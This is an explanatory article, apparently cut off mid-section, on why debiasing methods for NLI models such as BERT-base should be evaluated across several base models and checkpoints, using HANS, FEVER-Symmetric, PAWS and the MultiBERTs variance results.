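# Why debiasing methods for language models should be evaluated on several base models and on both biased and unbiased training data

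## What is dataset bias, and how do debiasing methods work?

Dataset bias is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the right answer but isn't part of the task. A language model trained on such data can score well by using the pattern but fail on inputs where the pattern no longer holds. Standard examples are the number of words that two sentences share and the presence of the word "not". Researchers also call these patterns shortcuts or spurious correlations, and they are a separate subject from social prejudice. Debiasing methods change the training data or the training procedure so that the model relies less on the pattern. Many of the best-known methods appeared between 2019 and 2021, and their inventors tested them mostly on one model, BERT-base, and on a few English datasets with well-documented biases.

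### Fine-tuning and natural language inference

BERT-base is a network of 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, which Google released in 2018 after training it on a large amount of unlabelled text. To use it for a particular task, a researcher adds a small classifier on top and trains the whole network further on labelled examples. This further training is fine-tuning, and the pretrained network that goes into it is the base model. For each example the model outputs a probability for every possible label. Write m(y) for the probability it gives to the right label, y. The loss on that example is then

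loss = −log m(y)

with the natural logarithm. A model that gives the right label 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the average of this loss over the training set; papers call it ERM, for empirical risk minimization. Every example counts equally, and that is the root of the trouble. A cue that works on most examples brings the average down, whatever its connection to the task.

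The task on which researchers have studied this most is natural language inference. The model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The usual training set is MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 392,702 training pairs. To make them, the researchers showed paid workers a sentence from a real text and asked for three new ones: one that was definitely correct given the original, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. These pairs come from the result:

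| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. |
| Neutral | I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. |
| Contradiction | Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. |

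The entailed sentence here repeats nearly all of its premise, and the contradicting one contains a negation. Both are habits of the workers. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, attribute the second to workers saving time, since negating a sentence is the quickest way to contradict it. To measure how much such habits reveal about the label, they tested a classifier that saw only the hypothesis and so could not judge whether it followed from the premise. It got 52.5% of MNLI's development examples right, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label.

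### Word overlap, and tests where it fails

The first habit produces a bias in which entailed hypotheses share more words with their premises than other hypotheses do. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) measured this overlap in MNLI as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. The average was 0.33 for entailment and 0.22 for the other two labels.

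The cue is stronger when the overlap is complete. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They found 2,158 labelled as entailment and 261 with another label. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise that was missing from the hypothesis, so a model could learn a second shortcut for those pairs and keep the first. All these pairs together make up well under one per cent of the training set, so it is striking that models learn the rule so thoroughly.

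McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to show that models rely on word overlap to predict entailment. It consists of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and in every pair, all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise. In half of the pairs, the premise entails the hypothesis. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor". In the other half it does not. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". HANS has only two labels, so scorers take the model's top choice among the usual three and count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%. BERT came close to doing this: it was nearly perfect on the entailment pairs, but got less than 10% right on most kinds of non-entailment pairs and none right when the two sentences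 only swapped subject and object.

An MNLI pair with high overlap is bias-aligned if its label is entailment, because the cue then predicts the right label, and bias-conflicting if it has any other label. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) calls an example bias-neutral if it lacks the biased feature altogether. HANS is a challenge set, which is a test that comes from a different source than the training data and on which relying on one known bias leads to wrong answers. Tests from a different source are called out-of-distribution, and tests from the same source, such as MNLI's own development set, are called in-distribution.

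Another pair of datasets used throughout this literature is *FEVER* (2018) and FEVER-Symmetric, which are for fact verification. Each FEVER example pairs a claim with evidence from Wikipedia that supports it, refutes it or leaves it open. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that a BERT model that saw only the claims classified 61.7% of examples correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The paper introduced FEVER-Symmetric, a test set that matches each claim with one piece of evidence that supports it and another that refutes it, so that the wording of the claim doesn't reveal the answer.

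Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labeled as paraphrases or not. Pairs that share most of their words are usually paraphrases. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built a test from pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, such as questions about flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. A BERT model with over 90% accuracy on QQP scored 33% on this test.

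He and colleagues gave these biases a common definition. They divide the content of an input x into g(x), the part that carries the meaning relevant to the task, and b(x), the biased features. The relation between g(x) and the label is stable across data sources, but the probability of a label given b(x) differs between the training data and the test data. Under this definition, the problem is how strongly a feature is associated with one label in one dataset, not the feature itself. A model needs the word "not", for example, to do natural language inference. The methods below therefore leave the input intact and change how much, or in what way, the model learns from each example.

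### Example reweighting

Three of the four methods need a second model, the auxiliary model, which is used only to identify training examples that can be solved using bias. It is weaker than the main model or receives only part of the input. The auxiliary model assigns probability a(y) to the correct label. If a(y) is high, the example can be solved without access to its full meaning, so it is probably bias-aligned.

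Reweighting uses this number in the simplest way. The researcher trains the auxiliary model, runs it over the training set, records a(y) for every example, and then trains the main model with the loss

loss = −(1 − a(y)) · log m(y)

Each example is weighted by one minus the probability that the auxiliary model gives to the correct label, so an example at 0.9 counts for a tenth of its usual weight and one at 0.1 counts for nine tenths. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses this weighting. Ravichander and colleagues also divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, so that only relative weight matters. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) raise the weight to a power γ and call the result debiased focal loss. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, and γ = 1 gives the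 weighting above. With their default, γ = 2, the example at 0.9 counts for a hundredth of its usual weight.

Schuster and colleagues had earlier reweighted FEVER claims without an auxiliary model. They chose the weights so that no short phrase would be strongly associated with one label. Weighting reduced the share of "did not" occurrences labeled "refutes" from 83% to 35%, close to the third expected with three labels.

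Bias-aligned examples, the ones that bias can solve, also teach a model a good deal of the real task, so deleting them lowers accuracy. When He et al. removed every example that a hypothesis-only model got right, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 65.5%. It fell to 51.7% when they instead used a model with hand-made overlap features to choose which examples to remove. Any method that downweights these examples also loses some accuracy.

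### Product of experts

The second method puts the auxiliary model inside the loss. For each label k, multiply the two models' probabilities and rescale so that the results sum to one:

c(k) = m(k) · a(k) / Σⱼ m(j) · a(j)

loss = −log c(y)

Training uses this loss to update only the main model's parameters. At test time, the main model makes predictions without the auxiliary model.

For example, suppose there are two labels and the main model gives the right one a probability of 0.6, so that its ordinary loss is 0.51. If the auxiliary model gives the right label 0.9, the products are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the right label and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the wrong one. The combined probability of the right label is then 0.54 / 0.58 = 0.93, and the loss is 0.07. If the auxiliary model gives the right label only 0.1, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, the combined probability is 0.14, and the loss is 1.95.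 If it gives both labels 0.5, the multiplication cancels out and the loss is the same as in ordinary training.

| Auxiliary model's probability for the right label | Combined probability | Product-of-experts loss | Loss under reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.95 | 0.46 |

The gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's score for the right label has size 1 − c(y). In this example, its size is 0.40 under ordinary training. Under the product of experts, it is 0.07 where the auxiliary model is right and 0.86 where it is wrong. The method therefore gives bias-aligned examples less weight than ordinary training does and bias-conflicting examples more. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues work out the two limits. When the auxiliary model is certain and correct, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from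 the example. When the auxiliary model spreads its probability evenly over the labels, the update is the same as in ordinary training. Work by He and colleagues derives the same formula by adding the two models' scores before converting them to probabilities, so that the main model learns only what the auxiliary model leaves over, which they call fitting the residual.

Clark and colleagues explain why multiplication is a sensible choice. Assume that, once the label is known, the biased features and the rest of the input are independent. Bayes' rule then gives

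p(label | whole input) ∝ p(label | rest) · p(label | biased features) / p(label)

The auxiliary model supplies the factor for the biased features, and p(label) can be ignored when the labels are equally common, as they roughly are in MNLI. For the product to be correct, the main model must supply the remaining factor, which is the desired unbiased prediction.

The independence assumption often fails, and Clark and colleagues constructed a case where it does. They put an artificial token before each MNLI hypothesis and a flag at the end. The token usually matched the label, and the flag marked the examples where the token was random. The auxiliary model saw only the token, while the main model saw both and, with the product of experts, learned to cancel the auxiliary model's mistakes. On flagged examples, it gave the label that matched the token a probability of 22.5%, compared with about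 33% for an unbiased model, so it had learned the bias in reverse. Their remedy, the learned mixin, raises a(k) to a power that the main model sets for each example. This brought the figure to 34.5%, but the power can fall to zero, which switches the debiasing off, and they needed a further penalty to prevent this on some datasets.

The product of experts and reweighting performed differently on another artificial bias, in which the token ruled out one of the three labels but gave no information about the other two. The auxiliary model then assigned the right label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were nearly equal and reweighting barely changed the training. Reweighting raised accuracy on the test with random tokens from 68.1% to 70.4%, while the product of experts raised it to 77.3%. A model trained only on random tokens reached 78.9%.

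### Confidence regularization

Both methods so far take training signal away from bias-aligned examples, and in-distribution accuracy usually drops as a result. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed to keep every example at full weight and change its target. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the base model in the ordinary way. This is the teacher, and t(k) is its probability for label k.
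2. Train an auxiliary model and record a(y) for every training example.
3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities according to a(y): s(k) = t(k)^(1 − a(y)) / Σⱼ t(j)^(1 − a(y))
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model to match the flattened probabilities: loss = −Σₖ s(k) · log m(k)

Suppose again that there are two labels and that the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.95. The new target for that label is 0.93 if a(y) is 0.1, but 0.57 if a(y) is 0.9, and it approaches 0.5 as a(y) approaches 1. The main model therefore still learns from examples that can be solved using the bias, but it learns to be unsure about them. The hope is that it will then rely less on the shortcut.

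### A second round on minority examples

The last method needs no new loss at all. It fine-tunes the model on the whole training set D, and then continues on a subset M of bias-conflicting, or minority, examples:

round 1: minimize the average of −log m(y) over D

round 2: starting from the result, minimize the average of −log m(y) over M

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues ran three passes through the data in each round, with a smaller learning rate in the second. For M, they used examples that a simple model never learned, or learned and then forgot, during its own training. With a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, they found 63,390 such examples in MNLI. Average word overlap in this subset is lower for entailment (0.26) than for the rest (0.30), the reverse of the usual pattern. A second round on the same number of randomly chosen examples barely changed the HANS score, so the improvement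 comes from the choice of examples rather than the extra training.

Independent evidence suggests that minority examples need more training time. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that BERT's loss on HANS-like examples within MNLI took more than 15 passes through the data to get near zero. Accuracy on these examples levelled off around the tenth pass, while average accuracy stopped rising around the fifth. Stopping training when the in-distribution score stops improving is therefore too early for these examples.

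### Where the auxiliary model comes from

One way to get an auxiliary model is to design it for a known bias. For word overlap, Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier on five features: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words appear in the premise, what share of them do, and two measures of how close in meaning the words of the two sentences are. For FEVER, the auxiliary model receives the claim without the evidence.

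An auxiliary model of this kind targets one bias and may protect against only that one. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only auxiliary model with the product of experts, BERT gained 1.7 points on MNLI examples that hypothesis-only models get wrong, but lost 1.5 on HANS. With overlap features, it gained 4.4 points on HANS and only 0.4 on those MNLI examples. In experiments by He and colleagues, however, a hypothesis-only model did help BERT on HANS, though less than overlap features did on two of the three kinds of pair. It is unclear why the results differ, and HANS scores vary a lot between training runs. An auxiliary model for one bias therefore can't be relied on to reduce another.

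The alternative is to use a weak model that isn't designed to target a particular bias. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) based the method in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* on how BERT learns. They added an artificial label cue to 30% of MNLI's examples, correct in most cases and wrong in the others. Early in training, BERT's accuracy reached 100% on test examples where the cue was right and fell to nearly 0% where it was wrong, suggesting that large models learn biases first. They therefore trained a copy of the main model on a small random subset, using 2,000 examples for three passes in one trial, and used it as the auxiliary model. Several passes over a few examples worked better than one pass over more, because the auxiliary model had to make confident predictions to be useful. They also gradually reduced the auxiliary model's influence during training so that the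 main model could recover some of the performance it would otherwise lose.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) limits the auxiliary model's size rather than its data. Its weak model is TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT. Alone, TinyBERT got 69.4% on FEVER's development set and 43.1% on FEVER-Symmetric, as expected of a model that relies on the claims. Using it in a product of experts raised BERT-base's accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 55.1% to 60.0% but lowered its accuracy on FEVER from 85.6% to 82.0%. Adding the ordinary loss back in recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on FEVER but gave up about two of the five points gained on FEVER-Symmetric. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) replaces the separate network with a small classifier on BERT's third layer, on the theory that the lower layers hold mostly surface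 information.

All of these methods assume that a weak model's correct answers come from bias. This can only be partly true. The bag-of-words model from He and colleagues reached 66.1% on MNLI, but as they point out, the words in a sentence carry some of its meaning, so part of that score comes from meaning rather than bias. Even when the training data contain no bias, these methods treat the easiest examples as suspect because a weak model gets them right.

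### The usual experiment

The standard test of a debiasing method compares two copies of BERT-base, one fine-tuned on MNLI in the ordinary way and the other fine-tuned on MNLI with the debiasing method. Researchers test both on MNLI's development set, to check whether the method lowers accuracy there, and on HANS, to measure how much it helps. The gain on each test is the debiased model's score minus the ordinary model's. The table collects results from 2019 to 2021, all on BERT-base, which is now a small and old model.

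| Source | Method | MNLI, ordinary → debiased (%) | HANS, ordinary → debiased (%) | Gain on HANS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Reweighting | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 | 6.8 |
| Clark and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 | 5.5 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.5 → 84.2 | 61.9 → 66.3 | 4.4 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Debiased focal loss | 84.5 → 84.0 | 61.9 → 69.3 | 7.4 |
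| Utama and colleagues, *Mind the Trade-off* | Confidence regularization | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 | 8.0 |
| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | Second round on minority examples | 84.4 → 83.1 | 62.9 → 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Utama and colleagues, *Unknown Biases* | Reweighting, weak auxiliary model | 84.5 → 82.3 | 61.5 → 69.7 | 8.2 |
| Ghaddar and colleagues | Reweighting and noise, auxiliary model inside BERT | 84.5 → 83.2 | 62.4 → 71.2 | 8.8 |

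Every method improves the score on HANS, but all except confidence regularization lower the score on MNLI. The gains on HANS are real, and ordinary BERT does badly on that test, but they are smaller than they look because guessing would score 50%. If a model at 69% still got every entailment pair right, it would be getting only 38% of the non-entailment pairs right. He et al. show performance on each label by reporting separate F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. With overlap features, BERT's F1 score for non-entailment rose from 7.8 to 70.9 on pairs that rearrange the words of the premise, but only from 0.4 to 41.2 on pairs where the hypothesis is a continuous piece of the premise.

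The rows also can't be used to rank the methods. Utama and colleagues ran the product of experts for *Mind the Trade-off* and got 69.2% on HANS, a gain of 8.1 points, with a standard deviation of 2.6 between runs. With the same base model and training data, this method has therefore gained 4.4, 5.5 or 8.1 points, depending on who ran it and which overlap features they used. Ghaddar and colleagues, who got the highest score, chose their settings by looking at the challenge sets, which they admit is not ideal.

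Debiasing also improved accuracy on the other two tasks. On FEVER-Symmetric, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3% with the product of experts, while Schuster and colleagues' phrase weights had earlier raised it from 58.3% to 61.6%. The second round of fine-tuning raised PAWS accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8% but lowered QQP accuracy by about two points.

A few of these papers also tested other networks. Clark and colleagues ran an older recurrent model, which gained at most three points on HANS. But BERT-base was the model the papers had in common, partly because earlier work had used it. Ghaddar and colleagues chose it so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

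## What can a test on one base model show, and what can it not show?

Comparing a debiased BERT-base with an ordinary one is a controlled experiment. Only the training method differs, so a reliably higher HANS score means that the method changed how this model generalizes. This shows that the method can work, but not that it works for language models in general, because BERT-base is one set of weights from one training run at Google.

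### Who has tested on BERT-base alone

BERT-base remained the usual choice after the first wave of debiasing methods. *Debiasing Masks* (2022) used it to test a method that switches off some of a model's weights instead of retraining the model with a debiasing loss. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) also used it for *DBR*, which hides the words that most influence a prediction and trains the model to give much the same answer without them.

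Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a similar model that Facebook trained on more text. They had a language model propose possible shortcuts in MNLI, then edited each shortcut out of some examples and checked whether the model's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten shortcuts and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not rely on cues for contradiction that BERT used. A researcher who tested only BERT would have concluded that models trained on MNLI generally rely on all nine.

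One good reason to choose BERT-base is that the results can be compared with earlier work. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), a study of whether graphs of sentence meaning help with natural language inference, took its model and training settings from earlier work for the same reason. BERT-base also takes little compute to fine-tune, so a small group can repeat each run several times and remove parts of a method one by one to see which matter. Each additional base model multiplies the number of runs.

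Results on the same base model are less comparable than they look, though. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base that ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. Sharing a base model may also lead researchers to copy scores instead of rerunning the experiment. Li and colleagues took the results of three rival methods from Ghaddar and colleagues, and their six scores for ordinary BERT-base on tests used in both papers match to the decimal. Their own method gets 68.6% on HANS, against 68.6% for reweighting and 68.7% for *Debiasing Masks*. They report no spread between runs, so readers can't tell whether these methods differ.

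### Three possible sources of a gain

Suppose that a debiased BERT-base beats the ordinary one by six points on HANS. The method may help pretrained models generally. It may instead repair a weakness of this particular checkpoint, meaning the saved weights from one pretraining run. Or the debiased model may have had a lucky seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights of the classifier and the order of the training examples. As a sum:

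observed gain = μ + c + e

Here μ is the average gain over all the checkpoints the researcher cares about, c is how far the gain on this checkpoint departs from that average, and e is the random variation due to the seeds. Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds averages out e but not c, because every run starts from the same weights.

### One hundred fine-tunings of one checkpoint

The size of e is well documented. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times in the ordinary way, changing only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples. The 100 models performed similarly on MNLI's development set. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two models agreed on the labels of 93.1% of the examples on average.

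On HANS they were not. The test has six equally large groups of pairs, one entailed and one non-entailed for each of three kinds of overlap. All 100 models got at least 93% on every entailed group. The non-entailed groups look like this:

| Non-entailed pairs in HANS | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis rearranges words of the premise | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
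| Hypothesis is a continuous piece of the premise | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Within the first group, accuracy on pairs that only swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%, although the lowest- and highest-scoring models had the same pretrained weights and training data.

The first group is a sixth of HANS, so a rise from 5% to 55% on it adds about eight points to the overall score, nearly as much as the largest gain from debiasing in the previous section. In an extreme case, luck alone could therefore explain the whole difference between one ordinary run and one debiased run.

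An average over several runs is much more reliable than a single run. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues ran each method five times. On HANS, the standard deviation was 1.1 points for ordinary BERT-base and 2.6 for the product of experts, which scored 8.1 points higher. The standard error of that gain is √(1.1²/5 + 2.6²/5), or about 1.3 points. Variation between seeds can't explain a gain that large, but it can easily explain the one or two points that often separate the best debiasing method from the second best.

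Later work suggests that the seed helps determine which kind of solution a run reaches, rather than only adding noise around a single solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the same 100 models by whether low-loss paths connect their weights. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting by performance on the rearranged pairs, so the models that handle word order and those that ignore it lie in separate regions of low loss.

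How much results vary between training runs also depends on the base model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of BERT-base and the larger BERT-large on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Some of that spread comes from the small test set. On an unlimited test set, the estimated standard deviation would be 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. Five runs may therefore be enough for one base model but far too few for another.

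### Twenty-five pretrained BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen kept the pretrained weights fixed and guessed that results would vary even more if the pretraining were repeated too. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained BERT-base 25 times, with different random starting weights and a different order of the text, and released all 25 checkpoints. Few groups could do the same, because each run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's AI chips. Sellam and colleagues then fine-tuned every checkpoint five times on each of several tasks, including MNLI.

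Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint gave the same answer on 93.6% of MNLI examples, compared with 90.1% for two models from different checkpoints. On the non-entailed half of HANS, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. Accuracy on that half varied by nearly 20 points across checkpoints. A paper that used any one of the 25 checkpoints would have reported its model as "BERT-base".

Google's original BERT-base, the checkpoint most commonly used, is also somewhat unusual. It scored higher on QQP than all 25 new checkpoints, and lower than they did on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Sellam and colleagues struggled to match it on all tasks with a single training recipe. Small differences in the recipe, and not only chance, may explain part of this. QQP is one of the three standard tasks in the debiasing literature, and most results on it come from this one checkpoint.

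### Why five seeds don't replace five checkpoints

Many papers average over five seeds and report the standard deviation, which looks careful. An invented example shows what this misses. Suppose that a method's gain varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 3 points, and between seeds on the same checkpoint also with a standard deviation of 3. With n checkpoints and k seeds on each, the variance of the average gain is

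3²/n + 3²/(n·k)

| Design | Pairs of runs | True standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 checkpoint, 5 seeds | 5 | 3.3 |
| 1 checkpoint, 100 seeds | 100 | 3.0 |
| 5 checkpoints, 1 seed each | 5 | 1.9 |
| 5 checkpoints, 5 seeds each | 25 | 1.5 |

Five checkpoints with one seed each give a better estimate than 100 seeds on one checkpoint, with a twentieth of the fine-tuning runs. A researcher who runs five seeds on one checkpoint also can't tell from those runs how uncertain the estimate is. Their spread gives a standard error of 3/√5, or 1.3 points, when the true value is 3.3.

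Sellam and colleagues found this pattern in real data, using a test of gender stereotypes in coreference, the task of deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation between a model's pronoun choices for 60 occupations and the actual gender balance of those occupations. The researchers trained five coreference models from each of the 25 checkpoints and averaged their scores. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the 0.05 expected if the checkpoint made no difference, so most of the variation came from pretraining.

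### The multi-bootstrap

The same paper introduces a statistical procedure, the multi-bootstrap, that accounts for the choice of checkpoint and the choice of test examples together. A debiasing method suits it well because a researcher can train every checkpoint both with and without the method. The steps are:

1. Fine-tune each of the n checkpoints in the ordinary way and again with the debiasing method. Record which test examples each model gets right. If there are several fine-tuning seeds per checkpoint, average over them.
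2. Draw n checkpoints at random with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all. Draw test examples in the same way, as many as the test contains.
3. Compute the average accuracy of the debiased models on this draw, then that of the ordinary models on the same draw, and subtract. This gives one simulated gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times. The spread of the simulated gains gives a confidence interval, and the share below zero is the p-value for the hypothesis that the method doesn't help.

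Using the same draw for both models in step 3 removes a lot of noise, because a checkpoint that does well in one condition tends to do well in the other. If the two conditions can't share checkpoints, for example because they use different architectures, the researcher draws the checkpoints separately and gets a wider interval. If there is only one checkpoint, step 2 picks it every time, so the procedure measures only the uncertainty from the test examples, and the result holds for that checkpoint alone.

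Sellam and colleagues applied it to a method for reducing the gender stereotypes described above, which continues pretraining on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across checkpoints before treatment, and from about 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards. Because these ranges overlap, a treated model from one pretraining run can have a higher bias score than an untreated model from another. Comparing each checkpoint before and after treatment does show a reduction, from an average of 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001).

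They also pretrained 25 models from scratch on the swapped text to see whether this works better than adding it at the end. The average score was lower again, at 0.192 compared with 0.256. Resampling only the checkpoints gave a p-value of 0.005, but resampling the 60 occupations as well raised it to 0.132, so the apparent improvement could be due to the particular occupations in the test.

All 25 MultiBERTs share one architecture and were built from the same kind of text, so a gain that holds across them is a finding about BERT-base and may not extend to other models. Comparing single checkpoints of different models covers more designs but can't rule out chance. When Bhargava and colleagues found that ordinary RoBERTa-base did better on HANS than BERT-large, they couldn't tell whether RoBERTa is a better design or whether this instance of it happened to turn out well.

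### How tuning inflates a result

Debiasing methods have settings, such as the power in debiased focal loss or the layer that feeds the auxiliary model. Choosing them by the score on the challenge set favours the debiased model. Suppose that ten settings of a method are equally good, and that a researcher runs each once on HANS. Suppose also that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, as Utama and colleagues found for the product of experts. The best of the ten runs will on average score about four points above the method's true level. Reporting that run inflates the gain over the ordinary model by about four points, because the ordinary model's score comes from one run of one setting.

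Ghaddar and colleagues tuned on the challenge sets and name four earlier papers that did the same. This kind of luck probably added little to their results, because they used one configuration for all three tasks, several others did about equally well, and their HANS score varied by only 0.2 points between seeds. The more serious problem is that a challenge set used for tuning no longer represents an unknown shift in the data. Utama and colleagues avoided this in their work on unknown biases by using the challenge sets only for evaluation.

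Unequal tuning of the ordinary model can matter even more. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary BERT-base with two training programs. The first, from a widely used software library, gave 83.7% on MNLI and 54.0% on HANS over three runs. The second, which they wrote themselves, gave 84% on MNLI and 69% on HANS over 16 runs, with a standard deviation of four points. That 15-point difference on HANS, obtained without debiasing, is larger than any gain from debiasing in the previous section. An ordinary model at 69% would match or beat most of the debiased models there.

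Training time is one likely reason. Bhargava and colleagues found that models need longer fine-tuning to generalize better to HANS, and that the extra training makes a lot of difference for the smaller BERT models. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reports that training for more than ten passes through the data significantly improves HANS scores in every condition, but the paper uses three passes because earlier work did. This keeps its results comparable with that work but leaves its ordinary model weak. Li and colleagues trained their debiased model for 12 passes. If they took the ordinary model's score of 62.4% from an earlier paper, as the matching figures suggest, part of their 6.2-point gain may come from longer training.

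Settings that suit one base model may be poor for another, so a method tuned on BERT-base may fail on a larger network only because it needs new settings. A method can also look best on BERT-base because its developers tuned it on that model and ran the competing methods with default settings.

The clearest evidence that rankings depend on such choices comes from research on social fairness. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) re-examines an earlier benchmark of methods that make a classifier treat demographic groups more equally. In that benchmark, which used one group of training settings, the best method was HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between a model's output and a protected attribute such as race. Ganesh and colleagues tested seven of the benchmark's methods on seven of its datasets, all tables of personal records, training small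 networks under seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network size.

HSIC's lead depended on the dataset and the training settings. On Adult, a dataset of census records, it offered the best balance of accuracy and fairness under the benchmark's own settings, but two other methods equalled or beat it under different ones. With very large batches and a high learning rate, most of the strong methods failed to train, and two that had looked mediocre gave good fairness scores. HSIC was also not clearly the best on the two smallest datasets. Ganesh and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that HSIC estimates dependence by comparing pairs of examples within a batch, and small datasets are trained with small batches. When they kept only the best results for each method across all settings, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and on one dataset all seven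 were.

The study tested fairness methods on small networks, so its rankings don't carry over to HANS or to language models. It also varied only training settings and left out methods that change the data before training or the predictions after it. But debiasing methods for language models have the same kinds of settings, and researchers have usually compared these methods under one training recipe on one checkpoint.

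## Do stronger base models gain less from debiasing?

Stronger base models, meaning those that score higher on a challenge set after ordinary fine-tuning, usually gain less from debiasing on HANS. Three debiasing methods tested on several base models all added fewer points to XLNet-large than to BERT-base, although for one method the difference was under a point. On PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric, large models have often gained at least as much as BERT-base.

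### Smaller gains on HANS

Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, trained two networks against each other. The main model tries to lower a weighted loss over the training examples, while a small auxiliary network sets the weights wᵢ so as to raise it:

loss = −Σᵢ wᵢ · log mᵢ(y)

The auxiliary network raises the sum by giving more weight to examples where the main model's loss is high. In MNLI, non-entailed pairs with high word overlap tend to have high losses, so the main model trains more on these bias-conflicting examples. The weights change with the main model's errors during training, unlike weights from an auxiliary model trained beforehand.

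The experiments applied minimax training to BERT-base and to three models with about 340 million parameters each: BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large. Each table cell shows accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy after minimax training, and the gain.

| Base model | HANS (%) | FEVER-Symmetric (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.6 → 72.8 (+10.2) | 55.1 → 62.5 (+7.4) | 36.0 → 53.7 (+17.7) |
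| BERT-large | 71.6 → 77.3 (+5.7) | 60.1 → 69.2 (+9.1) | 38.6 → 57.8 (+19.2) |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9 → 79.1 (+4.2) | 67.6 → 73.6 (+6.0) | 38.8 → 56.6 (+17.8) |
| XLNet-large | 76.1 → 78.6 (+2.5) | 68.5 → 76.2 (+7.7) | 44.7 → 62.9 (+18.2) |

On HANS, models with higher ordinary scores gain less from debiasing. The differences in gain from one large model to the next are under two points and may be due to chance, but XLNet-large gains only a quarter as much as BERT-base.

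Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, tested a different method on nine base models. Interpolated learning, or InterpoLL, changes the vectors that the classifier receives:

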